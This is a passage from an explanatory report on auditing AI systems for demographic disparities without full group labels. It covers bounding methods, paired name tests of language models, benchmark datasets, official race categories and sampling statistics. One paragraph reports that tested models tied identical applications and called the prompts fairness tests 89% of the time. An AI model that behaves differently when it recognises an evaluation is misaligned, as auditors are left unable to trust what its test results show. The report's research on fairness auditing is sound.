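Kallus and colleagues got clearer results from a medical example. They built a program to recommend a high or low dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using data on 4,891 patients whose correct dose doctors had already established. They compared true positive rates, meaning the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the program recommended one. Two genes that affect the response to warfarin served as the shared variables. Because these genes are closely related to both race and dose, the range was narrow enough to show that the program missed a larger share of the Asian patients who needed a high dose than of the other patients who did. Adding the patients' other medications narrowed the range further, but it remained unclear whether the true positive rate was higher for white or Black patients.

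*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that has a loan model and records of its applicants' savings and occupations, but not their ethnicity. A public file gives ethnicity by occupation. If each of the three variables has two values, there are eight possible combinations, and the two files leave two of the combinations' population shares free to vary. The researchers tried 100 values for each of these two shares, which gave up to 10,000 possible populations, and calculated the gap in loan approvals between ethnic groups in each population.

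In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true gap. Its average width was 56.9 percentage points, on a scale from −100 to +100. Ramineni and colleagues suggest using the average of the possible values as an estimate, since it differed from the truth by only 0.2 points on average. But that average is small because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out across thousands of simulations. The differences had a spread of about 15 points, so an evaluator testing one bank could get an estimate that is off by much more than 0.2 points.

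The method did better on Adult, the US census dataset. Every possible ratio of selection rates between women and men was below 0.8, so an evaluator with only the separate files could have concluded that the model fell short of the four-fifths rule. The study also tested two ways of estimating a single ratio by assuming independence. Both were almost exactly right on COMPAS data but were off by 0.047 and 0.162 on Adult. An evaluator with only the separate files could not have known which dataset suited the assumption. The bounds do not have this weakness, but the study calculated them for only three yes-or-no variables, and each additional variable doubles the number of combinations.

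### Paired tests

In a paired test, the evaluator gives a system two inputs that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the outputs. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious job applications. It requires no personal demographic data, because the evaluator invents the people and decides which group each name should suggest.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such a test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They asked each model whether to invite a candidate to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real American job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

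The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It invited only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. The two smallest of the nine gaps were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

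Because the profiles in a pair are identical except for the names, a consistent difference must come from the names. This is a stronger causal finding than an ordinary disaggregated evaluation can provide, but it answers a narrower question, because real applicants differ in more than their names. A model that ignored names but marked down graduates of certain colleges would pass this test, even though it might reject far more Black applicants than white ones. The test also compares only decisions, not error rates, because nobody can know whether an invented candidate would have done the job well.

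Even the narrow question is hard to answer reliably. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic signal.

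The models declared a tie every time they ranked otherwise identical applications side by side, whether the candidates had names suggesting different races or just different hobbies. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie under those conditions is poor evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, whose applications are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that "nothing here certifies fairness or unfairness in any deployed system".

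*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found a similar lack of differences in a medical setting. Young and Matthews described patients in pain to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated outright or signalled through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. For pain ratings, they could rule out gaps of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioid prescriptions is weaker, because a smaller study of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

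Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group, because an evaluator with only one cannot tell whether the model is reacting to the group or to the name itself. They also recommend measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They cite a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of identical reruns. If its answer changed equally often when an evaluator changed the patient's race, race might not have caused any of those changes.

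A name is also only one of many possible signals of a person's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated that the user was Black or white through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and measured how each cue changed the answers. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but changes from different kinds of cue for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made the answers more favourable for Black users and others made them less favourable.

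A paired test therefore measures the response to a particular cue. To work out what that response means for a whole group, an evaluator would need to know how many of the group's members give the cue. Tonneau and colleagues point out, for instance, that not all Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English and that not everyone who speaks it is Black.

### Benchmark datasets

A company that does not know its users' demographic attributes can test its system on other people who have agreed to provide theirs. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a set of photographs made for this purpose. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sony AI collected the 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants reported their own ages, pronouns and ancestry, were paid, and can withdraw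 their images at any time.

Xiang and colleagues used the images to test models on tasks such as detecting faces and verifying identities. They confirmed known biases and found some that nobody had documented, including worse performance on older people. They could calculate these group metrics because each person in the dataset has a demographic label. A benchmark of this kind therefore still needs labels, but they come from volunteers instead of a system's users.

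The FHIBE dataset can reveal potential disparities but not the actual disparities among the people a system serves. Its participants were crowdworkers recruited by commercial data suppliers. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, so a gap measured on the whole dataset might be larger or smaller among passengers at a European airport. The airport's photographs may also differ from FHIBE's in lighting, pose and camera.

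Benchmarks work best when many systems can process the same input. Any face detector can process a FHIBE photograph, but a bank's credit model may need financial records in the bank's own format and evidence of who later repaid. Volunteers outside the bank may not be able to supply either.

### Searches for poorly served clusters

Some methods search for people whom a system treats badly without defining groups in advance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applied one to a rule that DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, used from 2012 to 2023 to help choose whom to investigate. DUO paid larger grants to students who lived away from their parents, and it wanted to catch those who falsely claimed to do so. The rule gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address.

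The search program starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which the chosen metric varies most and splits it in two, until further splits would make the clusters too small. For the metric, Holstege and colleagues used the share of students whom the rule rated as high risk. They held back 20% of the records to check that any differences were not due to chance. Among 214,599 students from 2014, the program found three clusters, with high-risk shares of 3%, 19% and 50%. Students in the 50% cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents.

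The search could not show whether these students shared a demographic background. Holstege and colleagues therefore used tables from the national statistics office, which gave the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. They estimated that these students made up 41% of the worst-treated cluster, compared with 17% and 10% of the others. Without the tables, they would have known that the rule singled out vocational students living near home, but not that it disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background.

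This case is fairly easy for the program because it formed the clusters from the same three characteristics that the rule used. It mostly rediscovered which combinations the rule scored highly. It might be more useful with a complicated model that nobody can read directly. But because clusters are not demographic groups, a system could serve a group badly without producing a suspicious cluster if the group's members were scattered among many clusters.

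The Dutch records also illustrate the exception that Kallus and colleagues found, in which the shared variables predict the outcome perfectly. DUO's rule gave the same score to any two students in the same categories of education, age and distance. The tables are therefore enough in principle to calculate how often the rule rated each group as high risk, apart from small rounding errors. The statistics office still had to link individual students to their countries of birth to produce the tables. The tables are also not enough to determine whether the rule was wrong more often about one group, because DUO had established the true outcome for only 3,179 students.

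Other approaches that don't use group labels define fairness differently. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of the field, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe methods that try to improve results for the part of the data where they are worst. They warn that this part may consist mainly of cases the model happened to misclassify and may not correspond to any disadvantaged community. Another approach, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Someone has to define similarity, and the definition may conceal a disparity. DUO's rule would meet this requirement if similar students were those who matched on education, age and distance, because it treated such students identically.

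### Leaving the attribute out of the model

Developers sometimes remove race or sex from a model's inputs, an approach that Wang and colleagues call fairness under unawareness. This prevents the model from using the recorded attribute directly. It does not guarantee similar results for different groups, because the remaining inputs may be more common in one group than in another. The selection rate for group B is

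P(Ŷ = 1 | B) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | x) × P(x | B),

where x is a possible set of inputs and the sum covers all such sets. The first factor is the chance that the model selects someone with inputs x, and developers can keep the attribute out of it. The second is the share of B's members who have those inputs. That share is a fact about the population, and deleting a column from the model's data does not change it.

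Suppose a rule flags everyone who lives within five kilometres of their parents. If 60% of group B and 20% of group A live that close, the rule flags members of B three times as often, even though group membership is not one of its inputs. To discover this, an evaluator needs some data linking group membership to the rule's inputs or results.

DUO's rule worked similarly. It contributed to indirect discrimination even though it did not use ethnicity, nationality or migration background and its three inputs seemed neutral. The discrimination went unnoticed for more than ten years, during which the agency scored over 350,000 students. In 2024, the Dutch government apologised to students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation. A paired test that changed a student's name would not have exposed the problem, because the rule did not use names.

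A company can keep the attribute away from the model and still use it in testing. It stores the attribute in a separate file, runs the model on the usual inputs, and then matches the results to the attribute. In *Gender Shades*, for example, the programs never received the skin-type labels that Buolamwini and Gebru used to sort the results.

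## Choosing the groups and the source of the labels

An evaluator who needs the attribute A for each person has to decide which groups to compare and who assigns each person to a group. Two evaluators can test the same system on the same people and find different gaps between groups if one asks people for their race and the other judges it from photographs.

### Four kinds of label

A label can be self-reported, officially recorded, perceived by an observer or inferred by a model. These labels may differ for the same person, and each kind suits different questions.

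| Kind of label | Example | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | A volunteer ticks "Black" on a form | Does a face-recognition program fail more often on people who identify as Black? |
| Officially recorded | A national register gives a student's country of birth | Does a rule single out students born abroad? |
| Perceived | An annotator judges race from a profile photo | Do landlords reject applicants who look Black to them? |
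| Inferred | A model estimates race from surname and address | Is there probably a gap among millions of users whom nobody has asked? |

When the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last revised the racial categories for federal statistics, some members of the public argued that an observer's label is not always inferior to a self-reported one. According to OMB's (2024) summary of their comments, an observer's label measures a different concept and can help to study discrimination based on perceived race. For example, a landlord who turns down an applicant after seeing her photograph is reacting to the race he thinks she is. If he has misjudged it, her own answer will put his decision under the wrong group. Most comments on the subject nevertheless leaned towards banning the recording of someone's race without asking them.

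A legal claim may instead concern identity. If applicants allege that a lender's model rejects more members of their ethnic group, a stranger's guess from photographs is poor evidence of who belongs to that group, and applicants' own answers are better.

Official records are convenient, but Barocas and colleagues point out that institutions often assign the labels in them, so an evaluator who uses them assumes the institutions were right. Asking people is especially important when their answer may conflict with the record, as it can for someone who does not identify with the gender assigned to them at birth. Labels in official records may also come from different sources. The federal standard lets agencies take a person's race from someone who knows them, an older record or an observer if they cannot ask the person. Death certificates are a standard example of race recorded by an observer.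 An auditor who obtains race labels from a hospital or government agency therefore needs to find out who supplied them.

Inferred labels cover the most people for the least money, but Barocas and colleagues have more reservations about them than about other sources of labels. The guesses may be wrong, and treating a surname or hairstyle as a sign of group membership can stigmatise or alienate the people being labelled. Critics object to inferring gender in particular, however accurate the guesses are.

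Wrong labels of any kind tend to hide gaps between groups. Suppose a system has error rates of 4% and 12% for two groups of equal size, and annotators put one person in ten from each group into the other. If the mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their true groups, the measured rates are 4.8% and 11.2%, a gap of 6.4 points instead of 8. Non-random mistakes can do more damage. In *Gender Shades*, for instance, annotators' judgements of gender defined the groups and also served as the correct answers. If the annotators and the program both mistook a woman for a man, the study would have counted the program's answer as correct.

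### Social categories and observable properties

An evaluator can group people by social categories, such as race and gender, or by properties that an observer can see in a photograph, such as skin tone, hairstyle and glasses. People created the social categories, their boundaries differ between countries and periods, and people disagree about who belongs in which. Barocas and colleagues describe the trade-offs of each choice.

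Social categories matter because they shape how people live and how others treat them. Many of the most disadvantaged groups in a society are racial or gender groups, so a system that works poorly for them can worsen an existing injustice. But establishing who belongs to each group is difficult, both practically and ethically.

Observable properties such as hair length avoid some of this difficulty, but they also need definitions. Someone has to decide what counts as "short hair" and why it matters, if not for its connection with gender. Results for short-haired and long-haired people also do not show whether the system performs worse for women.

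When evaluators substitute another property for a social category, they most often use skin tone, usually in place of race. It is an imperfect substitute because every racial group includes people with a wide range of skin tones. For example, if a face detector misses 10% of people with darker skin and 2% of people with lighter skin, whatever their race, it will miss 7.6% of a racial group in which 70% of people have darker skin and 2.8% of one in which 10% do. The gap between these racial groups is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 8 between the skin tones.

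| | Share with darker skin | Share the detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Racial group 1 | 70% | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6% |
| Racial group 2 | 10% | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8% |

The gap is 8 points by skin tone and 4.8 points by race. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who reported the 8-point gap as a racial gap would overstate the difference between races.

Grouping people by skin tone can also miss a racial gap. Barocas and colleagues cite a study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found that five commercial speech recognisers had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white ones. The speakers had said the same words, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the errors came from how the programs processed sound. A speech recogniser never receives a speaker's skin tone, and grouping the recordings by it would only have made the racial gap harder to detect.

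Recording both kinds of attribute can help explain a gap. If a face-recognition program does badly on a hairstyle common among women, it does worse for women, and Barocas and colleagues consider it reasonable to call that a gender disparity. But an evaluator without hairstyle labels will struggle to find the cause. Each added attribute divides the test set into smaller groups, whose results are less certain.

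### Official categories

Evaluators who group people by race or ethnicity usually start from existing categories. In the US these are usually the federal ones, which have changed twice since 1977. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) set two questions. One asked whether a person was Hispanic or Latino, and the other asked for one or more of five races: White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. The 2024 standard replaces these with a single question that lets people select all that apply from seven categories, adding Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) to the original five. Both standards describe the categories as social and political, not biological.

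Asking about Hispanic origin and race in two separate questions produced poor data. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". An auditor comparing racial groups with these answers would have had no usable label for these people. In Census Bureau tests, a single combined question reduced the confusion.

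Some Afro-Latino commenters feared that people who are both Black and Latino would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question and not be counted as Black. The evidence is mixed. A national test with a sample of 1.2 million homes found no significant difference between the question formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos. But in a smaller set of interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had chosen both categories when they signed up. An audit would include those people in the error rate for Black people if it used their sign-up answers, but not if it used their answers to the combined question.

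Adding a category does not determine who will choose it. When the national test offered a MENA box, 12.6% of Armenian respondents ticked it and 79.0% ticked White. None of the Somali respondents ticked it, and 94.2% ticked Black. The instructions also affect people's answers. In later testing, the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group" caused a sizeable drop in the number of people who reported more than one, and OMB left it out.

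There is also no agreed count of the new Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) group. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center analysis that estimated the MENA population in 2024 at 3.1 million using ancestry alone, and at 5.2 million when race, birthplace, language and family relationships were added. An evaluator checking whether a test set includes enough MENA people could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they used.

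Evaluators also have to decide where to count people who choose several categories. The 2024 standard allows agencies to count them in every group they chose, to report common combinations separately, or to put them all in one multiracial group. The last option is the simplest but loses the most information. It can move over half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, into the multiracial group, so the error rate for either group would describe only a minority of its members. OMB tells agencies to use this option only alongside another. Most civil rights reporting under the older standard counted anyone who identified as Hispanic only as Hispanic, whatever their race, so a Black Latina's result would affect only the Hispanic figure.

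Auditors cannot yet count on finding the new categories in federal data. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for agencies to adopt them from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans, the second such extension. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, reported in September on a proposal to drop race from the census entirely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), every census since 1790 has collected race data, but agencies have begun to remove race questions from other collections and have already removed nearly all questions on gender identity. Losing the census data would also affect private companies, because BISG, the usual American method for inferring race, depends on census tables. LinkedIn's version still uses those from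 2010.

The European Union has no shared scheme for classifying people by race or ethnicity. Ireland's census asks about ethnic background, France's does not, and the Netherlands classifies people by where they and their parents were born. The audit of DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, therefore compared students by migration background. Migration background is not the same as race, since a Black student whose parents were born in the Netherlands may have no migration background in the statistics. A company that wants to compare its system's performance across several EU countries has to write its own categories and collect the answers itself, or compare groups that each country defines differently.

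### How merging groups hides a gap

Until agencies adopt the 2024 standard, federal data will generally still count MENA people as White. The invented figures below show how this can affect an evaluation.

| Group | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, European origin | 950 | 38 | 4.0% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 50 | 10 | 20.0% |
| Both, under the single label "White" | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
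| Black | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |

The gap an evaluator finds depends on the categories used, even when the system and its errors are the same. With the older categories, the evaluator compares error rates of 4.8% and 5.0% and finds almost no gap. With the newer ones, the evaluator finds that the system makes errors five times as often for MENA people as for people of European origin.

The merged rate is the larger group's rate plus s × d, where s is the smaller group's share of the merged group and d is the smaller group's rate minus the larger group's. If the larger group's rate is 4%, the smaller group's rate is 20%, and the smaller group makes up 5% of the merged group, the merged rate is 4% + 0.05 × 16 points = 4.8%. Merging can hide a larger gap when the smaller group's share is lower.

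This was a practical problem for Native Hawaiians, who made up about 3% of the old federal category "Asian or Pacific Islander". If a system's error rate had been 30 points higher for them than for everyone else in the category, the category's rate would have risen by only 0.9 points. In 1997, a committee of federal agencies recommended keeping Native Hawaiians in that category. Native Hawaiians argued that the combined figures could not reveal discrimination against them in housing, education or employment. OMB overruled the committee and placed them in a new Pacific Islander category, of which they would make up about 60%.

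Any broad category can have the same effect. "Asian" still covers people of Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese origin, among others, and an average for all of them may describe none of them well. The 2024 standard therefore requires agencies to collect more detailed data by default, although they can apply for an exemption. An evaluator can merge detailed groups later, for example if some are too small to report, but can split a broad group only by going back to the people concerned.

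### Where labelled data comes from

The choice of groups also limits where an evaluator can get data. The table compares the four sources that Barocas and colleagues describe.

| Source | Coverage of groups | Labels | Consent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a dataset | Often poor for small groups | Often missing or made for another purpose | Rarely possible to request | Lowest |
| Scraping the web | Better, with carefully chosen sources | Annotators usually add them | Rarely possible to request | Varies, but slower than reuse |
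| Operational data | Matches real users, but small groups stay small | Often missing | Sometimes possible to request | Varies |
| Direct collection | The evaluator can recruit for it | People can report their own | Easy to request | Highest |

Evaluators who reuse a dataset are often tempted to build group labels from whatever it already contains. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, studied this practice in photographs that annotators had described for other purposes. An annotator may write "female doctor" for a woman but "doctor" for a man, so the label appears most often where the annotator found something surprising. In Visual Genome, a widely used collection, annotators often called pairs of animals "mother" and "child", which a program searching for gendered words could mistake for people. Photographs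 that show both men and women have no single label, and leaving them out discards many images. Annotators seldom mention skin tone or ethnicity consistently, so the method cannot produce groups based on them. Hall and colleagues used such labels to look for broad patterns of error, but they warn that the results are not enough to certify that a model is fair.

Scraping gives the evaluator more control. *Gender Shades*, for example, took portraits from parliaments with many women. Scraping does not solve the problem of consent, because the photographer usually chooses a picture's licence and the person in the picture may know nothing about it. An Illinois law on biometric data has led to extensive litigation over such uses of pictures.

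Only operational data, meaning records from the setting where the system is in use, can show an evaluator what happened to particular people. Such data can sometimes be used before launch as well. For example, Chouldechova and co-workers used records that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania already held to test models for assessing the risk of child maltreatment. The company or agency may be able to contact the people in its records, but Barocas and colleagues suspect it will feel less need to ask them than if it were recruiting volunteers.

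Direct collection does best on everything except cost. In an early example, a set of videos from Facebook AI, paid actors stated their own age and gender. FHIBE, a more recent set of photographs that Sony AI collected with consent, adds self-reported ancestry. But the makers' choice of attributes limits what others can test. An evaluator who wants FHIBE results for the US racial categories would have to convert ancestry into race, so the labels would no longer be fully self-reported.

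Paying volunteers does not guarantee that everyone can take part. Park and co-workers found that many people with disabilities could not record and upload the video or speech samples that might have improved systems for people like them. Barocas and colleagues also cite an argument by Raji and co-workers that recruiting heavily from disadvantaged groups burdens them further and is itself unjust.

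### What companies do in practice

Development teams have often had none of these sources. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, whose products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops in which the team planned a disaggregated evaluation of its product, following the steps set out by Barocas and colleagues. Seven teams completed the workshops.

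The teams wanted to choose groups by consulting the people most at risk and experts familiar with them. Most had no process for doing so, because they normally dealt only with customers and users, and several relied instead on their own members' experiences. When setting priorities, they considered how severe a harm would be, but also how easily they could get data, how bad the publicity might be and which markets mattered to the business. Madaio and colleagues argue that such criteria can deepen existing inequalities. A group that is hard to reach and buys little would rank low on most of them, no matter how badly the system served it.

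Getting demographic data was another obstacle. One participant doubted that the company had any approved way to collect it, since its privacy rules restricted the personal information an evaluation needs. Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer their demographic details and samples of their messages. Participants saw the flaw in this, and one said the data would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". The messages would also have been mostly in English, even though managers were pressing teams to launch quickly in new countries.

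The study shows how these obstacles arise, but not how common they are. The sample was small and consisted mostly of people working on language products, and the researchers recruited participants through direct emails, message boards and referrals. The study also dates from 2021, before chatbots had a mass audience.

Newer evidence comes mainly from companies' accounts of their own systems. Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn combines the few self-reported answers it has with BISG estimates. The company decided never to assign a member to a single race, partly because the estimates can be wrong. It calculates probabilities when it needs them and deletes them afterwards. Meta also uses BISG, to check how it delivers advertisements.

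Airbnb measures whether hosts accept bookings from some groups less often than from others, and relies on a third party to estimate guests' demographics. Hosts may well respond to the race that a guest's name and photograph suggest, so an outsider's impression could be a better label here than the guest's own answer. LinkedIn tests how its ranking programs serve its members, and uses estimates based on surnames in place of self-reported answers, which most members have never given.

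## Sampling error, small groups and many comparisons

Test data covers only some of the people an AI system will judge. Another sample of the same size would give slightly different error rates, so a gap between two groups may come from who happened to be in the test. The risk is greatest for small groups, and dividing people by several attributes at once makes most groups small.

### Standard errors

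The standard error of an estimate is its typical variation from one random sample to the next. If p is a group's error rate and n is the number of its members in the test, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With 10 errors among 100 people, the estimated error rate is 10% and its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 4% to 16%. Over many samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many people.

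The standard error of a difference between two groups combines their separate standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If two groups of 100 people each have an error rate of 10%, the standard error of the difference between their rates is 4.2 percentage points. Increasing the second group to 10,000 people would only reduce it to 3.0 points, because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison.

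The simple formula fails for very small groups. If a system makes no errors on 20 people, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator knew the true rate exactly. Wilson's interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for medical models, avoids this problem and gives a range of 0% to 16% for the same 20 people.

The n in the formula counts only the people in the metric's denominator, which for a true positive rate are those with Y = 1. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares the true positive rates of a hospital readmission model for two racial groups, which had 43 and 31 readmissions. If the true rate in the second group were 50%, the standard error of its estimate would be 9 percentage points, no matter how many other patients the group included. The 31 readmissions also came from only 24 patients, and repeated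 records of one person carry less information than records of different people.

### Sample size and the value of knowing labels in advance

An evaluator can calculate beforehand how many people a test needs. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists and want an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting a gap of a specified size. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

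n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, the evaluator needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people per group.

The last column of the table applies to an evaluator who draws users at random without knowing their groups, when one group makes up 2% of users.

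| Error rates to tell apart | People needed per group | Random records needed to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 34,000 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 190,000 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 735,000 |

If the evaluator already has everyone's label, 680 records from the small group and 680 from the rest are enough for the second row. Drawing a chosen number of people from each group is called stratified sampling.

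The random sample does have the advantage that more than 33,000 of its 34,000 records come from people outside the small group, so the evaluator would know the error rate for the rest of the population almost exactly. About 400 people from the small group would then give the same power, but finding them would still take about 20,000 random records, compared with 1,360 for the stratified sample.

The saving matters most when the true outcome is expensive to establish. If a doctor charges $10 to review each case, the stratified test costs $13,600 and the random one about $200,000. An evaluator who doesn't know users' groups could ask them first and send the doctor only 1,360 cases, but would need answers from about 34,000 people to find 680 in the small group.

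Estimating users' overall error rate from a stratified sample requires weighting each group's error rate by its true share of users. If a group makes up 2% of users but half the sample, and its error rate is 15% compared with 10% for everyone else, the raw average is 12.5%, while the weighted average is 10.1%.

An evaluator cannot sample more people than a group contains. If a group makes up 2% of a company's 10,000 users, it has only 200 members. An evaluator who wants to predict the system's performance on future members of that group will have to accept an imprecise estimate or recruit people from outside the company's user base.

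### Overlapping confidence intervals

Evaluators often draw a confidence interval around each group's error rate and conclude that there is no disparity if the intervals overlap. LinkedIn also uses a check of this kind. Overlap is weak evidence of no disparity, because intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

Suppose a system has error rates of 10% and 15% in two groups of 500 people. The 95% confidence intervals are 7.4% to 12.6% and 11.9% to 18.1%, which overlap. But the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 2.1 points, so its 95% interval is about 0.9 to 9.1 points, which excludes zero.

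Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap requires a larger difference between groups than testing the difference directly, because the two methods combine the standard errors differently. If each group's standard error is SE, the intervals separate only when the estimates are at least 1.96 × 2 × SE apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × SE, so the estimates must differ by 2.77 times that standard error, while a direct test requires only 1.96 times.

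With 680 people per group and true error rates of 10% and 15%, a direct test would detect the gap about 80% of the time, but the two groups' confidence intervals would not overlap only about half the time. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but when they overlap, the evaluator needs to calculate an interval for the difference itself to judge whether the groups differ.

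### The largest gap among many groups

Even when a system has the same true error rate for every group, chance alone produces a gap between the highest and lowest observed rates. Suppose the true rate is 10% for each of ten groups, and the test includes 100 people from each. The observed rates will scatter around 10% with a standard error of 3 points. On average, the highest will be about 15% and the lowest about 6%, a gap of 9 points.

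| Number of groups | Average gap, 100 people per group | Average gap, 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 3.5 points |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest-minus-smallest gap, the ratio and the variance. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences on average. An evaluator who compares 15 age groups and 40 language groups may therefore conclude that a system is more unequal by language than by age only because there are more language groups.

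Lum and colleagues propose a correction for the variance, which measures how widely the groups' error rates are spread:

corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average squared standard error.

In the example of ten groups, the observed variance and the squared standard error both average 9 squared percentage points, so the difference between them averages zero, which is correct.

A second problem arises when evaluators estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test records and recalculating the result, because each resample adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance. Even with the correction, none of 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value of zero. When they also subtracted the noise from bootstrapping, more than 99% of the intervals contained it. On Adult, the set of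 US census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, but the intervals included zero after both corrections.

This correction does not apply to the largest-minus-smallest gap. For that, an evaluator can use a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the people evaluated and recalculates the gap. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the errors, so the recalculated gaps show what chance would produce. In the example of ten groups, the real gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a method for auditing medical models, uses a version for true and false positive rates that shuffles labels only among people with the same true outcome.

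### Adjusting for many comparisons

Testing many groups separately makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a system with no disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing every pair among 24 groups would take 276 tests and produce about 14 false alarms on average. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* instead compares each group with everyone outside it, which would reduce the 276 tests to 24.

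That study also applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts as statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.25%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no true gap. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. To tell error rates of 10% and 15% apart at the stricter level, an evaluator would need about 1,300 people per group instead of 680.

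The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/20 of 5%, the second with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value that passes and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. This is meant to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the flagged groups on average. The method suits an exploratory evaluation, where a flag leads to further study. The Bonferroni correction makes more sense if a single flag could lead to a public accusation.

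Both corrections depend on accurate p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 26 groups and paired each of four statistical tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Two of the tests still produced far too many false flags at the group sizes studied.

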